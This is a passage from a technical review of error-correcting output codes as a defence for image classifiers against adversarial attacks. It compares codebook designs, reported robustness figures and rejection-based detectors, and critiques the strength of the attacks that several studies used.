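| Leader in April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

The leading model beats the adversarially trained coded ensemble by almost 30 points, but much of that gap comes from the leading model's size and data, so it is weak evidence of how good the codes are. The smaller networks are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the code adds little or nothing to adversarial training.

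Coded ensembles have also lost their apparent advantage in accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training still lowers this accuracy. Bunzel puts the average drop on CIFAR-10 at 7.6 points, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. But the current leader is nearly 8 points more accurate on clean images than the 16 separate bits without adversarial training.

The second entry in the ranking shows why a coded ensemble would need more than a standard AutoAttack run. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the features, to a network like the top-ranked one. Its accuracy under AutoAttack appears to be 75.28%, which would put it first, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust model. When testers ran AutoAttack's two forms of PGD using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench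 uses to rank it. A decoder with a tanh can also interfere with gradients, so the same precaution would apply.

The missing experiment is to train 16 one-hot networks of the same architecture, each on adversarial images made for that network alone, and then attack both this ensemble and the ensemble of 16 single-bit networks with AutoAttack and with targeted margin-loss PGD on the raw outputs. Both ensembles would have about 8 million parameters, and any remaining difference in robustness could be attributed to the code and its loss.

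## Does the choice of codebook matter?

A codebook that gives several networks the same task can undo the benefit of giving each bit its own network, because those networks tend to fail on the same images. Among codebooks that avoid this, no study has shown under a strong attack that one is more robust than another. Researchers have built codebooks by algebra, random search, optimisation and learning from data, usually with the same two aims.

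### Distant rows and dissimilar columns

The rows (codewords) should be far apart, and the columns (binary tasks) should split the classes in different ways. A column and its complement define the same task. In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song and colleagues give an example with three classes and four columns, two of which are (1, 0, 0) and its complement (0, 1, 1). Three classes allow only three different splits, so any codebook with four columns has to repeat one or include a constant column.

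A standard Hadamard matrix includes a constant column. If every bit had its own network, the network for that column could output +1 for every image. Deleting the column from the 16-bit code for ten classes leaves the minimum distance at 8.

Longer Hadamard codes have a less obvious defect. Verma and Swami took the first ten rows of matrices with 16, 32 and 64 rows. The standard construction builds each matrix from four copies of the one half its size, with the signs of the last copy reversed:

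H₃₂ = [ H₁₆  H₁₆ ; H₁₆  −H₁₆ ]

The first ten rows all lie in the top half, so the 32-bit code is the 16-bit code written twice, and the 64-bit code is the 16-bit code written four times. All three contain the same 15 useful tasks. If Verma and Swami used this construction and gave each of their four networks consecutive bits, all four networks in the 64-bit ensemble learned the same 16 bits. The result would be an ordinary ensemble of four classifiers with the same code, although the argument for the design was that its members solve different problems.

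Keeping rows far apart and keeping columns far apart become conflicting aims as codes get longer. More columns allow more distance between rows, but with ten classes a column has only ten binary entries, so there are only 1,024 possible columns. Suppose every column has to differ from every other column, and from that column's complement, in at least three classes. Each column then needs 11 patterns to itself (its own and the ten that differ from it in one entry), and so does its complement. That makes 22 patterns per column, so at most 46 columns fit, and a 64-bit code can't meet the condition.

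### Random search with thresholds

Philippon and Gagné looked for codebooks by trial and error. They generated random rows one at a time and rejected any that came too close to an earlier row. Once they had ten rows, they compared the columns with one another and with one another's complements, and replaced randomly chosen rows until every pair was far enough apart. These are the minimum distances they required:

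| Code length | Between rows | Between columns | Between a column and another's complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 bits | 3 classes | 3 classes |
| 32 bits | 16 bits | 2 classes | 1 class |
| 64 bits | 32 bits | 1 class | 1 class |

The 16-bit Hadamard code would fail this test, because its first and ninth columns differ for only two classes. At 64 bits, the thresholds rule out only exact repeats and exact complements.

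They say longer codes didn't help because the columns were more alike. This is plausible, but they lowered the column thresholds whenever they lengthened the code. Comparing two codebooks of the same length but with different column separation would have tested the explanation directly.

### Which class gets which codeword?

A finished codebook still leaves a choice, because ten codewords can be assigned to ten classes in about 3.6 million ways. Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tested all of them. They started from a known bound on the training error of a coded classifier, which for the hinge loss is

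error ≤ ε · ℓ / ρ

where ε is the average loss on the binary tasks, ℓ is the number of columns and ρ is the minimum distance between rows. In a 16-bit code with a minimum distance of 8, the error can't exceed 2ε. The bound shows why distance isn't everything. A codebook that doubles ρ at the same length gains nothing in the bound if its tasks are so hard that ε doubles too.

Reassigning the codewords leaves ρ unchanged but changes the binary tasks, and therefore ε. Evron and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each possible split of the ten classes and combined these classifiers to build every assignment, which avoided training millions of models. With a random eight-column code on MNIST, test accuracy ranged from about 77% for the worst assignment to 88.5% for the best. The average training loss on the binary tasks accounted for 78% of the variance. The best assignments gave similar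 codewords to similar classes. The assignment mattered much less for a 15-column Hadamard code, in which all codewords are equally far apart.

These results are for clean images, and the preference could reverse under attack. If "cat" and "dog" have similar codewords, few of the tasks require the networks to tell cats from dogs, which makes the tasks easier. But an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog then has fewer bits to flip, and the two classes already look alike. Other designers have therefore given similar classes distant codewords. Evron and colleagues ran no attacks, so their experiment doesn't show which policy is more robust.

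### Choosing columns by integer programming

In 2021, Gupta and Amin, in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, replaced trial and error with an optimisation that can prove its answer is the best possible. Ten classes allow 511 usable columns. The variable x_i is 1 if the codebook includes column i and 0 if it doesn't, and the programme maximises the smallest distance between any two rows,

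min over class pairs (s, t) of [ sum of x_i over the columns i that separate s from t ]

subject to a limit on the total number of columns and to

x_i + x_j ≤ 1

for every pair of columns that are too similar. For ten classes, this last condition produces 11,475 constraints. Gupta and Amin reduced them to 695 by looking for groups in which every column is too similar to every other. At most one column from such a group can be in the codebook, so one constraint on the whole group replaces all the pairwise ones. For 18 classes, the same trick reduced 616 million constraints to about 1.1 million.

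With 20 columns for ten classes, the solver found a codebook with a minimum distance of 10 and proved that no other codebook satisfying the constraints has a larger one. The programme can also exclude columns that split the classes unevenly, or aim for larger distances between classes that are hard to separate.

The column condition, though, does not seem to exclude near-complements, which are pairs of columns that divide the classes almost identically but with the labels swapped. To keep them out, the programme requires the distance between two columns to be at most L − ρ, where L is the number of columns and ρ is now the smallest distance allowed between columns. With L = 20 and ρ = 3 the limit is 17, but a column has one entry for each of the ten classes, so two columns can differ in at most ten places. The reported number of constraints, 11,475, supports this reading because it is exactly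 the number needed to exclude only pairs at a distance of 1 or 2. Excluding near-complements as well would take 14,025.

### Learning the codebook

A fixed codebook does not depend on what the images look like. In *The Effect of Error Correcting Output Codes and Learnable Output Codes*, a student project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Shaikh (2021) trained a second network to produce the codewords. Training alternated between this network and the image classifier on the same classification loss. Shaikh compared the learned 16-entry codewords with a 16-bit Hadamard code, using the same image network and a tanh decoder for both.

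On CIFAR-10, the learned code had slightly higher clean accuracy than the Hadamard code (87.1% against 86.2%) but much lower accuracy under PGD (13% against 34%). Pulling the learned codewords towards Hadamard ones during training reduced accuracy under PGD to 10%. On MNIST, both codes had 34% accuracy under PGD.

Training with a loss on clean images does not directly push codewords apart, so a weaker result for the learned code would be unsurprising. But the 34% figure is doubtful, because Verma and Swami had measured 9.9% for a single network with a 16-bit Hadamard code. The gap between these two similar studies is larger than the gap between the learned and Hadamard codes. Shaikh also trained the two networks with different losses, using a hinge loss only for the Hadamard one, and did not use an adaptive attack.

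Chou and Chen's *Contrastive ECOC* (August 2025) builds the two design aims into training. The method starts from SimCLR, a technique for learning features without labels, in which a network learns to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same image and different outputs to different images. Chou and Chen add a layer that turns the features into a codeword, along with a loss for column separation:

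L_col = sum over pairs j < k of cos(c_j, c_k)

Here the column c_j lists the values of bit j for all images in a batch, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two columns. The loss falls as bits stop agreeing, but it keeps falling if they start to disagree systematically, because the cosine between a column and its complement is −1. Four unrelated columns have a total loss of 0, while two copies of one column and two copies of its complement have a total loss of −2. The loss is therefore lower for one task repeated four times than for four different tasks. The rest of the training works against this, since different images have to get different codewords, but squaring each cosine would have removed the problem.

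Row separation comes in a second stage, which uses labels. Chou and Chen set aside some labelled images and average the network's outputs for each class to get the class's codeword C_k. The row separation loss for an image with output c is

L_row = −log [ exp(cos(c, c⁺)/τ) / sum over k of exp(cos(c, C_k)/τ) ]

where c⁺ is the output for an image of the same class, the sum runs over the codewords to be kept away, and τ sets how strongly the nearest ones count. This loss pulls images of a class together and pushes them away from other classes' codewords. Cross-entropy and hinge losses based on the same cosines complete the second stage.

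The three variants differ in when the codebook is fixed. ACL-PF calculates it once, after the first stage. ACL-CFPC recalculates it for every batch and adds a penalty on the two most similar codewords. ACL-TFC trains a new network from scratch to match the final codebook from ACL-CFPC, which stays fixed. Chou and Chen compared the variants with two classifiers without output codes, a standard one and one pre-trained with SimCLR.

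| Test | Standard | SimCLR | ACL-PF | ACL-CFPC | ACL-TFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 86.3% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 4.6% | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 92.7% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 7.8% | 3.8% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 35.1% |
| GTSRB, clean | 92.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 57.9% |
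| GTSRB, PGD | 1.8% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 13.0% |

ACL-TFC did best under PGD on all three datasets. But on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, its clean accuracy was 34 points below the standard model's, a large loss for a gain of 11 points under PGD. The other two variants did worse than SimCLR on GTSRB.

The most informative comparison is between ACL-CFPC and ACL-TFC, because they share a codebook. On CIFAR-10, ACL-CFPC kept 3.2% accuracy under PGD and ACL-TFC kept 14.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, they kept 12.7% and 35.1%. Changing how the network trained on the codebook therefore made a bigger difference than anything in the table that could be credited to the codebook itself.

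Chou and Chen claim in their introduction that the learned codes outperform manually designed and random ones, but they report no results for either kind. They cite *Efficient Error-correcting Output Codes for Adversarial Learning Robustness* (Wan, Alpcan and colleagues, 2022), which had also proposed codes as a defence, but don't test against it. Training ACL-TFC's network on random codewords of the same length would have been an easy control, since the method already treats the codebook as fixed.

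Chou and Chen tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, and state neither the perturbation limit nor the number of steps. Their decoder applies softmax directly to cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. With ten orthogonal codewords, even a perfect output gives the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 23%, and each wrong class about 8.5%. The loss can't saturate as it did in Verma and Swami's ensemble, but an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally. Trying each wrong class in turn could therefore lower accuracy much further, as with the network of Pang and colleagues.

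### Has anyone changed only the codebook?

Gupta and Amin came closest to testing whether the choice of codebook matters. They trained a separate ResNet-18 for each codebook column on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks on MNIST, all without adversarial training. They then used the same decoder and the same version of the PGD attack for every codebook.

| Codebook | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
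|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Random dense | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| One-hot, one network per class | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Integer programming, single network | 15.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The optimised code beat the random one by 5 points on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, but lost to it by 11.5 points on MNIST. Every pair of codewords differs in 10 positions in the optimised code and in 8 to 14 in the random code. The optimised code therefore has the larger minimum distance, but its loss on MNIST suggests that minimum distance alone does not determine robustness. Gupta and Amin suggest that the random code happened to suit the classes in MNIST, but this is hard to distinguish from chance with only one random codebook per dataset.

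In the last row, a single network with the optimised codebook had an accuracy of 0.3% at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for separate networks. Using separate networks was not enough on its own either, since their accuracy fell to zero with one-hot targets.

The attack may account for part of these differences. On CIFAR-10, the optimised code's accuracy fell from 76.3% on clean images to 24.0% at a limit of 2/255, then lost 7.5 more points as the limit rose to 8/255. This plateau suggests that PGD made no progress on some images at any limit. The decoder adds up the networks' raw logits, and the attack passes the sums through softmax and cross-entropy. If the logits were around 10, the ten positions that separate two codewords would put the correct class about 200 ahead, and the gradient would round to zero. One-hot codewords differ in two positions, so the lead would be about 40, which still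 leaves a gradient to follow. The same combination of raw outputs and cross-entropy made one of Philippon and Gagné's ensembles look much more robust than it was. Gupta and Amin used the same scores for prediction and attack to avoid gradient masking, but that doesn't prevent the gradient from rounding to zero.

Song and colleagues measured the largest effect of a codebook: accuracy under PGD dropped by 40 points when they filled half of their columns with complements of the other half. Their attack was weak, and the change may also have brought some codewords closer together, but a drop that large is a good reason to avoid columns that duplicate a task.

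The shortcut that Evron and colleagues used would make a fairer test practical. There are 126 ways to split ten classes five and five. Training one network for each would take about eight times as much computation as training a single 16-bit ensemble, and researchers could then assemble thousands of codebooks from the same networks without further training. Attacking a sample of these codebooks with targeted, margin-loss PGD would show how much robust accuracy varies between random codebooks, and therefore how large an optimised codebook's lead would have to be to count as more than chance variation.

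## Can output codes reveal an attack they cannot resist?

A code can detect more errors than it can correct. If its minimum distance is d, turning one codeword into another takes at least d wrong bits, so fewer errors always leave a string that isn't a codeword. A 16-bit Hadamard code, with d = 8, corrects up to three wrong bits and detects up to seven. Even when an attack changes a coded classifier's predicted class, the output may lie far from every codeword, and the system can then withhold its prediction or raise an alarm. This works fairly well against attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection. But on CIFAR-10, an attack that aimed for high confidence made a coded network more confident in its wrong answers than it normally is in its right ones.

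### Accept, correct or reject

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, built a classifier of this kind, RMAggNet, with a separate network for each bit. It rounds the outputs to bits and finds the nearest codeword. If that codeword is at most t bits away, the classifier returns the codeword's class. Otherwise, it rejects the image. Their 16-bit code has a minimum distance of 8, so t can range from 0 (an exact match) to 3.

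Suppose the codeword for "dog" is 1010 1010 1010 1010 and the codeword for "cat" is 1111 1111 1111 1111. An attacker starts with an image of a dog and alters it to flip output bits where the two codewords differ.

| Bits flipped | Output | Distance to dog | Distance to cat | Result at t = 3 | Result at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1111 1110 1010 1010 | 3 | 5 | dog | rejected |
| 4 | 1111 1110 1110 1010 | 4 | 4 | rejected | rejected |
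| 5 | 1111 1110 1111 1010 | 5 | 3 | cat | rejected |
| 8 | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | 8 | 0 | cat | cat |

After four flips, the nearest codeword is four bits away, so the classifier rejects the image at either setting. In general, the attacker must flip at least d − t bits to get a wrong answer accepted, which is five at t = 3 and eight at t = 0.

Lowering t reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, because clean images also produce wrong bits. If each of 32 bits were independently wrong 1% of the time, an exact-match rule would reject 28% of clean images. Fentham and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 27.7%, on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes. Allowing seven corrections reduced the rate to 2.1%. On MNIST, with 16 bits, the rejection rate for clean images was 3.2% at t = 0 and 0.3% at t = 3.

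Correction also makes the classifier more likely to accept meaningless images. A random 16-bit string has a 0.015% chance of matching one of ten codewords and an 11% chance of lying within three bits of one. The researchers' MNIST classifier accepted 0.12% of pure noise images with no correction (t = 0) and 33% with up to three bits corrected (t = 3). Both rates are well above those for random strings, so the networks' output bits are far from random even on noise.

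### Low confidence as a warning

A classifier can also reject an image when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. If the codewords are the first ten rows of a 16-bit Hadamard matrix, Verma and Swami's correlation decoder gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 29% each after the four flips above, so a threshold of 50% would reject that image.

They supported their claim of low confidence under attack with graphs of the highest class probability, using 2,000 test images for MNIST. The coded ensembles were very confident on clean digits but often unsure on images altered by PGD, where the probabilities had one peak at low values and another at high values. Attacked images that an ensemble labelled confidently often did look like the class it chose, while those it was unsure about often looked like no recognisable digit.

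They also tested images in which every pixel was random. The table shows how often the highest probability was below 0.9.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Two networks, one-hot | 90.5% | 49.5% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Four networks, 32-bit code | 100% | 98.9% |
| Adversarially trained baseline | 35.1% | 98.1% |

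On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained one-hot network gave high confidence to random pixels almost as rarely as the coded ensembles did, so a code isn't necessary for low confidence on such inputs. The 0.9 cutoff also favours the coded decoder. With the 16-bit code, a single undecided bit (a tanh output of 0) pushes the highest probability below 0.9 even if the other 15 are perfect, unless the undecided bit is the constant one. High confidence therefore requires a nearly exact codeword, which random pixels rarely produce.

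An attacker can aim for an exact codeword, but the attacks in these tests were untargeted. An untargeted attack only has to move the output away from the correct class, whether or not the output then matches another codeword.

### An attack that aims for confidence

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised the confidence margin (the threshold c) of their bit-level attack from 0 to 5 so that the attack would continue for longer.

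| Margin c | Success rate | PSNR | Typical change, in steps of 1/255 | Mean probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 38.53 dB | 3.0 | 0.194 |
| 1.5 | 87.6% | 37.48 dB | 3.4 | 0.063 |
| 2.5 | 86.3% | 37.02 dB | 3.6 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 85.1% | 36.07 dB | 4.0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 35.40 dB | 4.3 | 0.001 |

Over the same range, the mean probability of the wrong target class rose from 0.546 to 0.993, while the network had given the true class a mean probability of only 0.908 before the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that, at c = 5, no threshold on the highest probability could separate attacked images from clean ones.

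Reaching the extra confidence raised distortion by about 3 dB, which makes the perturbation 43% larger, but its typical L2 norm was still about 0.94, within the limit of 1.0 that Philippon and Gagné used. Success dropped slightly because images that fooled the network without reaching the margin no longer counted.

A defender might flag suspiciously confident outputs, since 0.993 is well above the average for clean images, but the attacker could then choose a smaller margin.

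The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack raised the wrong class's mean probability from 0.328 to 0.914, but with a larger drop in success rate, from 62.3% to 42.3%. A confidence check would have looked much more useful to someone who tried only that attack.

### Would an exact match stop the attacker?

After breaking the coded ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues left readers to work out whether it would be more robust if it rejected every output whose bits didn't all match a codeword. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack designed for that rule, but two experiments come close.

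In the confidence experiment above, the margin applies to the bit furthest from its target value, so in every successful image at c = 5, each logit has the sign the attacker wants and a magnitude of at least 2.5. These images therefore match the wrong codeword in all 16 bits, and an exact-match rule would accept them all. However, the 16 bits in that network shared their first six layers, which probably made them easier to flip together.

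The other experiment used fully separate networks. Fentham and colleagues ran white-box PGD on RMAggNet. To get usable gradients, they replaced the final step from bits to a class or rejection with a neural network while generating the images. They compared the result with 16 ordinary networks that all had to agree. These are the MNIST results for two L-infinity limits:

| Classifier | Wrong at 0.1 | Rejected at 0.1 | Wrong at 0.3 | Rejected at 0.3 |
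|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMAggNet, t = 0 | 2.2% | 56.4% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| RMAggNet, t = 3 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 88.9% | 9.0% |
| 16 ordinary networks, unanimous | 9.6% | 39.8% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The exact-match rule reduced wrong answers by more than half at the larger limit, and did much better than requiring ordinary networks to agree. But it didn't classify a single image correctly at that limit, and 41.1% is only a lower bound on the wrong answers an attacker could force. The paper describes no attack aimed at a particular wrong codeword.

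The result of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. On the same classifier, the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, left 0.7% of images correctly classified at an L2 limit of 3.0, and the exact-match rule rejected all the others. PGD at the same limit produced wrong answers on 19.4% of images. The Boundary attack probably stopped once an image was rejected, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to put the classifier out of action.

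Separate networks on CIFAR-10 would be the harder case for an attacker. When Philippon and Gagné attacked their 16-network ensemble, few outputs matched another codeword exactly, so the rule would have rejected most of the successful attacks. But their attacks weren't designed to produce an exact match. A proper test would run the bit-level attack on that ensemble with a margin above zero and a fixed perturbation limit.

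### Measuring disagreement between bits

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, use a finer measure of error than the Hamming distance. They applied it to semantic segmentation and to object detection, in which a network finds and labels objects. The network produces N outputs h between 0 and 1 for each pixel or object, and the decoder correlates them with the codeword C_k of each class, written as +1s and −1s:

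q_k = C_k · (2h − 1) / N

If h is exactly a codeword, q is 1 for its class and 0 for the others. Otherwise, some values may be negative, or they may not add up to 1. The decoder therefore finds the closest valid set of probabilities p, and the size of the correction measures how inconsistent the bits are:

error = |p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_M − q_M|

For the dog image with four flipped bits, q is 0.5 for "dog" and "cat", 0.25 for three other classes, −0.25 for three more and 0 for the last two. The closest valid probabilities are 0.35 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.10 for each of the three classes where q is 0.25. The error between q and these probabilities is 1.5, whereas an exact codeword has an error of 0.

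The simplest detection score is the average of this error over the image, and it triggers an alarm if it reaches a threshold. Clean images with many uncertain pixels also have large errors, so Görnhardt and colleagues trained a small network on clean images to predict the error from the class probabilities. One version of the score measures how unusual the prediction errors are for the image as a whole, and another counts the pixels whose error exceeds the predicted 85th percentile.

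The percentile version worked best for segmentation on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AuROC), the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. It also shows how many altered images the detector caught when it raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones. All figures combine five perturbation strengths. The Metzen attack is designed to change the labels of car pixels only.

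| Perturbation | AuROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.9% | 79.3% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 82.5% |
| Metzen attack | 75.9% | 31.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.5% | 32.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.4% | 30.0% |

Across all five perturbations, the AuROC was 80.2%, compared with 71.6% for a one-hot network that used the entropy of its probabilities as the score. The code explains only part of such gains. With another architecture on Cityscapes, entropy gave 72.5%, the new error measure applied to one-hot outputs gave 76.9%, and Hadamard codes gave 80.4%. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, the one-hot detectors did slightly better overall, and all the methods performed closer to chance.

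For object detection on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the best coded detector had an overall AuROC of 74.4%, against 61.2% for the best one-hot detector that needed only one pass through the network. Its AuROC was about 94% for attacks that invent or mislabel objects. For attacks that make objects vanish, its AuROC was 70.6%, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught only 1.7% of the attacked images, so it flagged them less often than clean ones. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that the network confidently labels the missing objects as background. Because "no object" is one of the coded classes, this confident error has consistent bits and the detector does not flag it.

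### Attackers who know about the alarm

The attacks in these experiments used the network's gradients but took no account of the detector. FGSM and PGD followed the loss on the decoded class probabilities, and the object-detection attacks followed the detection loss. An attacker who knew about the alarm could instead maximise

L(x + δ) − λ · s(x + δ)

where L is the original loss, s is the detection score and λ sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. The decoder is differentiable, so the average error supplies a gradient directly. Counting pixels above a percentile doesn't, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation for that step.

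Ordinary noise is an easier problem than an attack because it doesn't adapt to the detector. If a threshold catches 90% of images with a certain kind of noise, it should catch about 90% of similar images later. An attacker can keep searching for an image that is both misclassified and below the threshold, so a detection rate measured on past attacks may be a poor predictor of the rate on new ones.

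Noise sometimes scores lower than an attack. At the lowest strength on Cityscapes, the AuROC was 51.4% for Gaussian noise and 90.9% for FGSM. Such weak noise hardly affected the segmentation, so missing it did little harm. At the highest strength, the AuROC for Gaussian noise was 91.4%. For PGD, it fell from 99.9% at a strength of 4 to 91.9% at 16, although the stronger attack did more damage. On Pascal VOC, the detector couldn't reliably find either kind of noise, with an AuROC of about 50% for both.

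Tramèr and colleagues showed that an informed attacker can defeat a different defence, a generative classifier with its own detector. Attacking the classifier alone got past the detector on 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Altering images so that their internal features matched those of a clean image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. Matching features works against many detectors because any score calculated from those features will also look normal. LOTS applies the same idea to a coded network's logits and would be a natural first test of the new Hadamard detectors.
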